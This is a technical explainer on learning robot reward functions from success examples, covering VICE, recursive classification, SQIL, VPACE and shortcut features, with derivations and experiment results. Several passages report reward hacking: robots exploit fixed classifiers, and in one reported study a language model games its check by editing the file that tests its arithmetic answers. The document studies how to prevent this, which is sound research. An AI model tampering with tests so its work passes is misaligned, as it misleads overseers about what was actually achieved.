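4. Improve the policy, with the discriminator's output as the reward and the chosen query as the objective.
5. Go back to step 2.

The discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The term $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, which the learner already knows. Training the discriminator changes only $p_\theta$, a neural network that scores the event. The reward is then

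$$\log D-\log(1-D)=\log p_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

If $p_\theta$ is 0.6 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.2, then $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The first term of the reward favors the event, and the second gives a higher reward for actions that the policy rarely takes, which supplies the entropy bonus.

This loop resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning that includes VICE, makes this comparison, with the policy as the generator.

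### Why the negatives have to be fresh

A classifier trained once, before the robot starts to learn, is reliable only on scenes like those in its training data. Training then steers the policy toward the scenes that score highest, which may be unlike any in that data. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) gives the example of a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot found an unusual arm position for which the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker.

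In VICE, such a trick stops working after the robot starts using it, because the odd position then appears often in the comparison set but never among the success examples. If it makes up 30% of the latest records, the ideal density ratio there is 0/0.3 = 0, so the next round of training removes the reward.

The robot's real successes also count as negatives, which lowers their scores. If every example shows the finished task and so do 30% of the robot's records, the ratio for a finished task is 1/0.3 = 3.3, still well above the ratio for any failure. As the policy comes to match the examples, the ratio falls to 1 and $D$ to 0.5. The reward is then 0 everywhere, because the discriminator can no longer separate the two sets.

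Retraining works only if the camera image shows the difference between the trick and a real success, and only after the robot has tried the trick. The original VICE draws its negatives from the current policy, so once the robot abandons a trick, that trick no longer appears among the negatives. Later training could then raise its score again, and the robot could return to it. Keeping negatives from earlier in training guards against this.

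### What this comparison set does to nuisance features

An ideal VICE discriminator learns the density ratio of the previous section. If $q(s)$ is how often the current policy visits a state, then

$$p_\theta(s,a)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{success})}{q(s)}\;p(a\mid s,\text{success}).$$

The lamp therefore cancels out only if it is on as often in the success photographs as in the current policy's images that show the mug in the same place.

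The theory behind VICE assumes that the negatives cover all states uniformly, in which case $p_\theta$ would follow the density of the success examples alone. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their negatives are biased because they come from the states the policy visits. In the earlier example, where the lamp is on in half of the photographs and in 10% of the robot's images, the algorithm as they ran it therefore favours lit scenes by 9 to 1.

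If the robot can't reach the switch, more rounds of training don't help, because the lamp is still on in 10% of each new batch of negatives. If it can reach the switch, turning the lamp on at first earns an extra log 9, or about 2.2 points, at every step. The robot therefore turns the lamp on more often, which makes a lit lamp more common among the negatives and shrinks the bonus until the lamp is on half the time. If the lamp is on more often than that, the robot earns a bonus for turning it off. The robot ends up reproducing the photographs' mix of light and dark instead of ignoring the lamp.

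Fu and colleagues describe the objective as imitation, in which the policy should produce states that match the examples. As the robot gets better at the task, any mismatch it can't remove accounts for more of the remaining difference between its states and the examples.

The derivation of the ANY query also assumes that each example shows the first moment the event happens. A user breaks this assumption by photographing the mug after the arm has returned to its resting place. The discriminator can then use the arm's position to distinguish the photographs from the robot's own first moments of success.

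### The 2018 experiments

Fu and colleagues tested the whole method on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point had to travel through a small maze to a goal. The learner received overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels and 1,000 success states as examples. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a place 3 metres away. The learner received the robot's joint angles and position instead of images, and 500 success states. In Pusher, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal. The learner received images of the same size as in Maze, the arm's joint angles and velocities, and 10,000 success states.

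The experiments compared VICE with a fixed classifier, which was trained once on the success states and an equal number of states from a random policy. They also included a learner given the true binary reward, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials, so lower is better.

| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
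|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The clearest result is that the fixed classifier failed on Ant and Pusher. With the ANY query, the ant finished farther from the goal than it started, assuming the distances are in metres. Since the fixed classifier had the same success states as VICE, the gap between them is most likely due to VICE's fresh negative examples, though the two classifiers also differ in form.

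VICE beat the true reward on Ant and Pusher. The true reward is accurate but gives no guidance until the robot happens to enter the goal region, while the discriminator's score can rise gradually on the way there. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of the block and the arm. In the maze, the true reward was enough to learn from and gave a better result than VICE. When the method had to learn the event, the choice between ALL and ANY made little difference.

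None of these experiments tests invariance. The main ones don't vary the lighting or the background, and the appendix on training details doesn't mention such variation either. The same simulator probably generated both the examples and the robot's experience, in which case most nuisance features matched automatically. The ant's joint angles come closest to a nuisance feature, since success depended only on where the ant was, but the experiments don't measure how much those angles affected the score. The experiments do show that a robot can learn from outcomes alone, in the simulators of 2018 and with hundreds or thousands of examples.

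### VICE on real robots

The original algorithm wasn't practical for real robots. It discarded its data after each policy update, so it needed millions of time steps. It also needed an action with every success example, which a photograph doesn't contain. In 2019, Singh and colleagues solved both problems by drawing negative examples from a *replay buffer*, a store of the robot's experience from throughout training, and sampling the missing actions from the current policy.

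This version of VICE failed the mug task described earlier, but with 80 success images per task it draped the cloth in all ten test trials and shelved the book in six of ten. A fixed classifier failed every trial of all three tasks. (The version that succeeded at all three also asked a person for labels.)

Variational inverse control with events also had to deal with a discriminator that separates the success examples from the robot's attempts too well. Telling a photograph of a finished task from a robot's clumsy early attempts is much easier than doing the task. The discriminator soon gives every scene the robot can reach a score near zero, so the robot can't tell which of its attempts was better.

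Their remedy was *mixup*, which trains the discriminator on blends of two images. A blend that is 70% success photograph and 30% robot image gets the label 0.7, so the discriminator learns a score that changes gradually between failure and success. *REBOOT* (2023), which applied VICE to a robot hand that turns objects in its fingers, found that mixup and a penalty on steep changes in the score were essential for stable learning from images.

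*Self-Improving Robots* (2023) also used mixup, and it randomly cropped and shifted the discriminator's input images. Its success examples were the last few states of each demonstration. If the learner crops and shifts both the success images and the robot's own images, the discriminator can no longer tell them apart by their exact framing. This varies the framing equally in both sets without the user having to take more photographs, but it can't vary a lamp or a tablecloth in the scene.

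Other systems used VICE alongside other components. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a robot hand with only a camera for input practised two tasks unattended: turning a valve to within 15 degrees of a target and moving beads to within 2 cm. The full system succeeded from nearly every starting position. A simpler learner that also used VICE rewards failed from most of them when nobody reset the objects between attempts, so the reward alone can't account for the difference. *Dexterous Manipulation from Images* (2022) used a four-fingered hand on a robot arm and gave it images of intermediate outcomes as well as the final one.

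### Fixed and retrained rewards in 2025 and 2026

Some recent robot systems, such as *WoVR+*, have gone back to classifiers that stay fixed while the policy learns. The labelled failures in *WoVR+* reduce the need for new negative examples, but the policy could still exploit the classifiers.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a large pretrained reward model that scores video frames against a written instruction. The evidence is indirect, because the model doesn't learn from a user's success examples. They used it to train policies in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward was instead the simulator's true completion signal, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

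On a real arm, the same policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before this training. The reward model scored wrong-drawer openings well above the many attempts that achieved nothing, so training turned some of those attempts into successes and others into wrong-drawer openings. A VICE discriminator would in principle learn to score wrong-drawer openings low, because they would accumulate among the negatives and match none of the success examples.

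A better fixed detector can also help. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot had to put a lid on a pot, and an unadapted vision-language model often falsely detected success. When the method tuned the model's prompt on demonstrations, the robot's success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher.

Retrained discriminators are now also used outside robotics, usually with full demonstrations as the positive examples. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trained one alongside a model that plays chords. It began with one discriminator update for every five policy updates so that the two would learn at a similar pace.

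*Right in the Right Way* (2026) did the same for a language model that could cheat on arithmetic problems by editing the file that tests its answers. Training on the test result alone led the model to edit the file. Adding a discriminator nearly eliminated this, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The paper hypothesizes that the mechanism is the same as in VICE: once cheating becomes common, the discriminator associates it with the model's own output and rewards it less. The paper doesn't claim that the method will always prevent cheating.

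Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, change where the positives come from. Their discriminator, $\hat f$, separates the robot's own successful episodes from its failed ones, and it scores every step of an episode, not only the outcome. The reward is

$$r(s,a)=r^{\text{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{\hat f(s,a)}{1-\hat f(s,a)}\right),$$

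where $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the discriminator, and the clip keeps its contribution between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. The second term is VICE's reward in a new role. They prove that, if actions have certain results and the learner counts visits to each state exactly, this addition doesn't change which policies are best.

On three tasks with a real arm, the method passed an 80% success rate much sooner than training on $r^{\text{out}}$ alone, which made no progress on two of them. In simulation, it also beat a variant that used only the successes from the first few attempts as positives. But when the robot started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the method did no better than a standard imitation method with fixed positives and fresh negatives. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the tasks were simple enough for a fixed set of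 successes to suffice.

Another of their tests is directly relevant to VICE, whose negative examples include the robot's successes. They deliberately mixed successful episodes into the negatives, and the more they added, the more slowly the robot learned. Even if the scores stay in the same order, the gap between the scores for success and failure shrinks.

Taking both sets from the same robot and camera removes the mismatch between a user's photographs and the robot's own images, but it doesn't remove every false cue. Suppose half of the episodes take place in daylight, and the robot succeeds in 60% of those but only 20% of the rest. Daylight then appears in 75% of the successes and 33% of the failures, so a discriminator that used lighting alone would give six times higher odds of success in daylight. The method also needs someone or something to judge whether each episode succeeded. A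 person did this in the real-arm experiments, whereas VICE must learn to judge success from the examples.

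## How does recursive classification of examples work without a reward function?

Recursive classification of examples (RCE) trains one classifier to predict whether the robot will solve the task later, given what it observes and does now. Eysenbach and colleagues introduced it in 2021. VICE learns a score for success and then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on that score, whereas RCE learns directly which actions lead to success. RCE still relies on a density ratio, so a mismatch between the user's photographs and the robot's experience affects it too.

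### Predicting future success

RCE learns from the success examples and from *transitions*. Each transition records a state, the action the robot took there and the next state, but not whether the action eventually led to success.

To define future success, pick a future moment at random, with nearer moments more likely. The chance of picking the moment $\Delta$ steps ahead is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^\Delta$, where the *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the present moment has a chance of 10%, the next step 9% and the one after that 8.1%. Write $e_{t+}=1$ if the task is solved at the chosen moment. Its probability under the policy $\pi$ is

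$$p^\pi(e_{t+}=1\mid s_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{\Delta=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\Delta\,p^\pi(e_{t+\Delta}=1\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The probability is 1 if the mug stays on the coaster from now on, but only 0.1 if it slides off for good after one step. RCE therefore favours success that comes soon and lasts, whereas VICE's ANY query would count both outcomes as successes.

Now imagine a training set in which the positives are state-action pairs that led to success at the chosen moment, and the negatives are pairs drawn from all of the robot's experience. Give the positives a total weight of $p(e_{t+}=1)$ and the negatives a total weight of 1. The ideal classifier is then

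$$C(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a\mid e_{t+}=1)\,p(e_{t+}=1)}{p(s,a\mid e_{t+}=1)\,p(e_{t+}=1)+p(s,a)}.$$

Dividing $C$ by $1-C$ cancels the denominator, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=\frac{p(s,a\mid e_{t+}=1)\,p(e_{t+}=1)}{p(s,a)}=p^\pi(e_{t+}=1\mid s,a).$$

For the ideal classifier $C$, the ratio $C/(1-C)$ equals the discounted probability of future success. Since a probability can't exceed 1, $C$ never exceeds 0.5, and 0.5 means that success is certain.

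### Deriving the loss in three steps

The usual way to train this classifier would be to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}=p(e_{t+}=1)\,\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a\mid e_{t+}=1)}[\log C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a)}[\log(1-C(s,a))].$$

The robot's experience provides samples for the second average, but the first can't be sampled because nobody knows which actions led to success. Eysenbach and colleagues get around this in three steps.

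1. Use Bayes' rule to replace the unknown positives with all of the robot's state-action pairs, each weighted by its chance of future success. The objective becomes $\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a)}[\,p^\pi(e_{t+}=1\mid s,a)\log C+\log(1-C)\,]$.
2. Split that chance into success now and success later:

$$p^\pi(e_{t+}=1\mid s_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^\pi(e_{t+}=1\mid s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

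3. Use the success examples to estimate the part for success now, and the classifier's own ratio at the next step, $w=C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})/(1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}))$, to estimate the part for success later.

The result is an objective that needs only the data at hand:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[\log C]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{transitions}}\big[\gamma w\log C+\log(1-C)\big].$$

The first term raises the classifier's output for success examples, and $\log(1-C)$ lowers it for everything in the robot's experience. The term with $w$ raises it for actions that lead to states that the classifier rates highly. The classification is recursive because this term uses the classifier's prediction for one moment to help label the moment before.

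The full derivation in the appendix also multiplies the first term by $p_U(e_t=1)$, the share of the user's states that were successes. The main text drops this factor, which makes every ratio too large by the same multiple. If 5% of the user's states were successes, a lasting success has a ratio of 20 instead of 1, and $C$ is 0.95 instead of 0.5. The best policy stays the same, but the ratio is no longer a probability.

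### The Bellman equation and a worked example

In reinforcement learning, a *Bellman equation* relates the value of acting now to the reward now and the value at the next step. Substituting the classifier's ratio into the split in step 2 gives one for RCE:

$$\frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)}=(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right].$$

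The term $(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$ takes the place of the reward. RCE never computes this term because its loss uses the success examples instead.

In this example, $\gamma=0.9$, the mug stays on the coaster once it is there, and the robot's actions always work. Every ratio in the table starts at 0, and we repeatedly apply the equation to all the states at once.

| | Mug on coaster | One step before | Two steps before | Three steps before |
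|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio after 1 update | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio after 10 updates | 0.651 | 0.551 | 0.461 | 0.380 |
| Final ratio | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Final $C$ | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.448 | 0.422 |

The examples show only the finished task, but the ratio spreads back from there to earlier steps, so the robot can tell a better action from a worse one several steps before the task is finished.

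Eysenbach and colleagues prove that when the learner stores a separate number for each state and action, RCE's average updates match this procedure and the classifier converges. They also prove that if the classifier is ideal, always choosing the action with the highest $C$ gives a policy at least as good as the old one. The convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks, which the experiments used.

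### The algorithm in order

1. Collect success examples. They need no actions.
2. Run the current policy and add the transitions to a replay buffer.
3. Draw a batch of success examples, and let the current policy choose an action for each.
4. Draw a batch of transitions, let the current policy choose the next action, and compute $w$ from the classifier.
5. Train the classifier toward the label 1 on the examples, with weight $1-\gamma$, and toward the label $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$ on the transitions, with weight $1+\gamma w$.
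6. Adjust the policy toward actions with a higher $C$, and return to step 2.

For a transition that puts the mug on the coaster permanently, $w=1$ and the label is 0.9/1.9 = 0.474, as in the table. The method therefore doesn't treat the robot's own successes as plain failures, whereas an ordinary classifier trained on success examples and unsorted experience does.

The derivation strictly requires actions from the average of all the policies that filled the buffer, but using the current policy in step 3 is simpler and worked at least as well in tests. Averaging the label from one step ahead with a label from ten steps ahead mattered more in the experiments. This spreads information about success to earlier steps faster, and it substantially improved results on two of the three tasks tested, pushing a puck and opening a drawer.

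### The reward that the examples imply

RCE has no separate reward model, but its examples imply a reward. If the user visited each state as often as it occurs in the transition data, so that $p_U(s)=q(s)$, the term for immediate success is proportional to the density ratio $f(s)$. RCE uses this ratio even when the assumption is false.

Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) make this explicit in *Contrastive Example-Based Control* by defining the reward as a constant times the same ratio. They add that a user who assembles examples arbitrarily is implicitly defining a reward function. They also say that an agent can learn what a set of examples has in common, such as folded laundry, and that the colour of the clothes is irrelevant. But their formula makes colour irrelevant only if each colour is as common among the examples as in the robot's data on folded laundry.

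A mismatch can do more harm in RCE than in VICE. In the earlier lamp example, VICE took the logarithm of the ratio, so the lamp added about 2.2 points per step. RCE uses the ratio itself, so finishing in the light is worth nine times as much as finishing in the dark. With the main experiments' discount of 0.99, a robot that can reach the switch would gain from a detour of up to 218 steps to turn on the lamp. The bonus shrinks as lit scenes fill the replay buffer, but this can take a long time because the buffer also holds all the earlier experience.

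In their appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues say that RCE, unlike VICE, is guaranteed to find the best policy. This overstates the contrast, because the proof for RCE also assumes that $p_U(s)=q(s)$.

### Planning for the worst case

The assumption is doubtful when the user and the robot have different abilities, as with the person who tidies things onto a high shelf while the robot works near the floor. *Robust example-based control* drops it. The learner imagines an adversary who picks the user's visiting frequencies, $p_U(s)$, so as to make the policy look as bad as possible, and it looks for the policy that does best against that adversary:

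$$\max_\pi\min_{p_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p^\pi}\!\left[\frac{p(s\mid\text{success})}{p_U(s)}\right]p(\text{success}).$$

Here $p^\pi(s)$ is the share of discounted time the policy spends in state $s$. A state looks unreliable if the user visited it often relative to the number of successes it produced. The adversary can't make every state look unreliable, because the user's visit frequencies have to add up to 1.

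The adversary's best choice is to make $p_U(s)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p^\pi(s)\,p(s\mid\text{success})}$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$p(\text{success})\left(\int\sqrt{p^\pi(s)\,p(s\mid\text{success})}\,ds\right)^{2}=p(\text{success})\left(1-\tfrac12H^2\right)^2,$$

where $H^2=\int\big(\sqrt{p^\pi(s)}-\sqrt{p(s\mid\text{success})}\big)^2ds$ is the *squared Hellinger distance*. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. The best policy in the worst case is therefore the one that minimises this distance, which means that its visits match the success examples as closely as possible.

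Suppose half of the examples lie in a nearby cluster and half in a distant one, and the robot can spend all its time in the two clusters. The table leaves out the constant $p(\text{success})$.

| Share of time in the nearby cluster | Squared Hellinger distance | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

Eysenbach and colleagues ran a small navigation experiment with two such clusters. When RCE learned from a fixed set of transitions spread evenly over the area, the agent went straight to the nearer cluster. When it periodically collected new transitions with its current policy, the final policy visited both. According to them, frequent visits to one cluster make it more common in the data, which lowers the classifier's output there and makes the other cluster more attractive.

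The robust objective calls for this behaviour, but the algorithm doesn't optimise that objective. The RCE paper also proves that the robust solution is a fixed point of RCE with repeated data collection, so further training need not change a policy that has reached it. The paper calls this result "quite weak". The proof makes the strong assumption that some policy can match the success distribution exactly, and such a policy would have to spend every time step, including the first, in a success state. The proof also doesn't show that training will ever reach the fixed point. Even there, every state has the same estimated chance of success, so all policies look equally good and nothing keeps the robot to the robust one.

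The robust objective also has a drawback when the user varied the lamp to show that it doesn't matter. If the two clusters are instead finished tasks in the light and in the dark, the numbers in the table stay the same, so a robot that always finishes in the dark gets half the value of one that splits its time evenly. The objective protects against errors about the user's habits by favoring robots that reproduce all the variation in the examples, including variation they should ignore. In his account of the work for a general audience, Eysenbach leaves designing versions that cope with users' differing abilities as an open problem.

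### Seven tasks without images

The main experiments covered seven simulated manipulation tasks in which the learner received measurements such as positions instead of images. A robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, put a lid on a box and move an object into a bin. A robot hand had to open a door and hammer a nail into a board. The learner received 200 success examples for each task.

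RCE did better on all seven tasks than every method it was compared with, including VICE and several others that learn a reward with a classifier. None of them made any progress on the bin or hammer task. The closest competitor was *soft Q imitation learning* (SQIL), which gives every success example a reward of 1 and everything in the robot's experience a reward of 0. It made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

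Two details make RCE's lead harder to interpret. For the bin task, Eysenbach and colleagues changed how RCE combined its two classifiers' predictions, which were too small, and this substantially improved the result. Their version of SQIL also lacked the ten-step labels that had helped RCE so much, so part of RCE's lead over SQIL may come from those labels rather than from recursive classification.

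RCE failed when the examples were states drawn at random from whole expert demonstrations. This follows from the loss, which treats every example as a finished task, so a hand halfway to the hammer would count as success. The project's web page also shows RCE failing on another task, in which the hand had to pick up a ball. The agent made some progress but couldn't keep the ball in the desired place.

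### What the image tasks show about invariance

Three further tasks used images. Two of them, clearing the table and reaching for an object of changing size, were described earlier. In the third, the arm had to reach for a red puck that appeared in a different place in each episode. RCE learned both reaching tasks, while the other methods made some progress on them, but more slowly.

In the position test, success depends on the gripper's position relative to the puck, so the puck's place on the table is a nuisance feature, like the coaster's. But the puck's position barely varied. The paper gives a range of 0.04 by 0.04 in the simulator's units, presumably metres. The environment code that Google Research (2024) released has a full range of 0.4 by 0.4, a hundred times the area. A policy that always moved the gripper to the middle of the small square, regardless of where the puck was, would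 stop less than 3 cm from the puck's centre. This policy could also have scored well, because the experiment measured the net distance the gripper moved toward the puck.

The size test varied the nuisance feature more widely. The code from Google Research has a single routine for choosing sizes, which draws the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 and half the height from 0.005 to 0.045. (The paper gives the lower limit for the radius as 0.1, probably a misprint for 0.01, since 0.1 is above the upper limit.) The success examples and the robot's episodes apparently both use this routine, so the test sizes seem to lie within the range of the examples. With 200 examples, most new objects would be close in size to one the learner had already seen.

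The result therefore doesn't show what happens with a much larger object. The paper also doesn't mention moving the object in this test. If it stayed in place, the robot could have succeeded by always going to the same spot.

As far as the paper describes these tasks, neither test varied the lighting or the background, and neither did the table-clearing task. The released code can give the object a random colour, but the paper reports no experiment with this option.

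The image network is another reason for caution. RCE first passes each image through an *encoder*, a network that turns pixels into a shorter list of numbers. In these experiments the encoder had random weights and was not trained, because this worked at least as well as training it and was much faster. The encoder therefore could not learn to discard the lamp or keep the object, so any invariance had to come from the layers after it.

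RCE and all the other methods failed on image versions of the seven harder tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect the cause is the general difficulty of learning values from images when each prediction depends on the next one. They also report that the classifier's predictions were poorly calibrated, even when the policy worked well, so its output isn't a reliable probability that the robot will succeed.

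### Learning from a fixed record

RCE normally collects new experience as it learns. Hatch and colleagues developed a method for learning from recorded trajectories alone, called *learning to achieve examples offline* (LAEO). It first trains a model to distinguish states that came after a given state and action from states drawn at random from the record. The ideal output of this model, $f(s,a,s_f)$, satisfies

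$$e^{f(s,a,s_f)}=\frac{p(s_f\text{ follows }s,a)}{p(s_f)},$$

so it measures how much more likely the action makes a future state $s_f$. (This $f$ is not the density ratio $f(s)$ above.) The value of an action is the average of $e^f$ over the success examples. If an action makes one of two examples three times as likely as usual and the other half as likely, its value is 1.75.

A nuisance feature that stays fixed through an episode can rule out some of the success examples. If the room is dark and the robot can't change the lamp, a lit photograph shows an impossible future, so its $e^f$ is 0. Only photographs taken in the dark can then help the robot compare actions, unless the model fails to detect whether the lamp is on. If the set has no dark photographs, an ideal model gives the robot no guidance.

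LAEO estimates values for the policy that collected the data and improves on that policy once, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. On six simulated tasks, two of them with images, it still matched or beat two methods that learn a reward first. In a version of an image task where the gripper hid the block whenever it reached down to push it, LAEO succeeded 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the better of those two methods.

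Another of its experiments, unlike RCE's image tests, tested a nuisance feature outside the range of the training data. The robot had to close a drawer that stood in one of five places during training. Hatch and colleagues then tested it with the drawer in those places, between them and beyond them. LAEO did best in the familiar places and worst beyond them, but it consistently beat a policy trained to reach individual goal states. That policy was a weak baseline because it averaged its behaviour over the old success examples, so it aimed at places where the drawer no longer stood. The learner also received the drawer's position as a number, so the experiment doesn't test invariance to the appearance of an image.

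### Adding examples of simpler tasks

In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) added success examples for the simpler tasks of reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing to shorten the robot's search for a way to reach the outcome. Their method, VPACE, learns a separate policy for each task. It switches between these policies during practice, and every policy learns from all the experience.

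The wider experience caused a new error. On the harder tasks, the learner sometimes gave a strange state, such as a gripper holding both blocks at once, a higher value than the success examples themselves, and the robot went there instead of finishing the task. VPACE therefore adds a penalty to the training loss when the value $Q(s,a)$ of the robot's own experience exceeds the average value of the success examples, $Q_{\max}$, or falls below the lowest possible value, $Q_{\min}$:

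$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Q(s,a)-Q_{\max},0)^2+\max(Q_{\min}-Q(s,a),0)^2\big].$$

With the paper's setting of $\lambda=10$, a state valued at 11 when the success examples average 8 adds a penalty of 90. The penalty applies to wrong states valued above the examples' average, but not to a wrong state valued at that average.

Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks with 200 examples each and on two real tasks with 50 each. A real arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL alone learned neither. Collecting all the examples for the real tasks took less than a minute. The inputs were again measurements, with a printed marker giving the position of the drawer or door. The learner's input therefore excluded lighting and background, so the experiments can't test whether the examples would have taught it to ignore them.

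### Why SQIL now beats RCE

The same experiments reversed the 2021 ranking. SQIL beat RCE in almost all cases, even without the value penalty. On the tasks from the 2021 paper, Ablett and colleagues gave all the methods the longer-range labels and extra information about the gripper and recent observations. RCE's original code, run without these changes, did no better than their own version of RCE. SQIL worked better with a reward of −1 instead of 0 for the robot's experience. It did worse when they replaced its squared-error loss with a classification loss like RCE's, so the loss may partly explain SQIL's advantage.

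SQIL's implied reward is also less sensitive to a mismatched lamp. When batches contain equal numbers of examples, with reward 1, and experience, with reward 0, a state's average reward equals the output of the ideal classifier for the density ratio. The finished task then has an average reward of 0.99 in the light and 0.92 in the dark, whereas under RCE the two scenes differ by a factor of nine. This protection is only partial, because both density ratios fall and SQIL's gap widens as the robot's own successes become common. Neither the 2021 nor the 2024 experiments tested this effect.

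Some policies in the 2024 experiments also earned high returns by exploiting the simulator. In the RCE paper's door and hammer tasks, they hit the door handle without grasping it and threw the hammer. Success examples don't rule out harmful ways of reaching the result. Ablett and colleagues made new versions of these tasks in which the hand could move only in small steps.

Adding states from full demonstrations to the examples lowered VPACE's best performance, and RCE also failed on such states. This is probably because the robot earns the same reward for an intermediate state as for the finished task. The 2026 method of Tsao and colleagues avoids this by giving a separate reward for completing the task, so it isn't example-based control. They leave extending their proof to environments where chance plays a part for future work.

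VPACE also adds random noise to each measurement in a success example, in proportion to how much that measurement varies across the examples. If a block is always in the same place, for example, its position gets no noise. Adding the noise gave a small but clear improvement in performance.

The noise is independent for each measurement, so it can distort the relation between them. In the earlier example, the coaster's position varied by 20 cm and the mug's distance from its centre by only 1 cm. VPACE's setting of one tenth would add about 2 cm of noise to each position and shift the mug by about 2.8 cm relative to the coaster, so some of the augmented success examples would show a failure. In their block-stacking tasks, Ablett and colleagues also gave the learner the relative positions as separate measurements. When the relation matters, these vary little across the examples, so they receive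 little noise.

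## Why do success classifiers still rely on irrelevant features, and what prevents it?

A success classifier relies on an irrelevant feature, called a *shortcut*, when that feature helps it tell the success examples from the robot's own images. Shortcuts arise because the two sets of images differ in ways unrelated to the task, because success at the task stops distinguishing them as the robot improves, and because neural networks tend to learn the simplest cue available. Researchers have tried two main remedies, which are to train the classifier to ignore any difference between images taken before any progress on the task, and to penalise cues that are more reliable in some conditions than in others. Both need information that a plain set of success photographs doesn't contain.

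### Where shortcuts come from

The most familiar cause is a systematic difference between the success photographs and the robot's images, such as a lamp that is on in 50% of the photographs but only 10% of the robot's images. Even an ideal classifier makes full use of such a difference.

A small set of success examples also differs from the robot's attempts by chance. In 100 photographs the tablecloth has 100 particular arrangements of folds, and a large network can memorise them even if the robot's tablecloth is no smoother on average. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in simulated robot arms that learned from images of people's demonstrations. When two irrelevant blocks were added to a lifting task, the discriminator separated the demonstrations from the robot's attempts perfectly, because it had memorised where the blocks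 started in all 100 demonstrations.

That study used full demonstrations, so applying its findings to sets of outcomes is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the discriminator received images without the demonstrator's actions and did the same job as the discriminator in VICE.

Shortcuts also gain influence as the robot improves. Suppose the mug appears to be on the coaster in 95% of the success photographs, and something blocks the view in the rest. The robot can't reach the light switch, so the share of its images with the lamp on stays at 10%. If the two cues vary independently in each set, the ideal score changes as follows.

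| Robot's images with the mug apparently on the coaster | Score with mug on, relative to off | Score with lamp on, relative to off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 361 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 19 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 95% | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

At first the mug affects the score forty times as much as the lamp. Once the robot puts the mug on the coaster nine times in ten, the lamp affects the score four times as much as the mug. Żołna and colleagues argue that this makes the reward uninformative, so the policy gets worse when it has nearly learned the task.

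Unlike the ideal classifier considered so far, a real neural network also has a *simplicity bias*, meaning that standard training tends to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label but need rules of different complexity. They measure complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible. In one dataset with 50 features, a single threshold on the first feature separates the two classes, while each of the other 49 features arranges them in five alternating bands.

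A network could reach 100% accuracy with any one of these features. To find out which it used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which destroyed its relation to the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature and stayed essentially the same when they shuffled all the others.

They found the same with images that placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always showed a zero and a car, and the other a one and a truck. Networks trained on 50,000 such images used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

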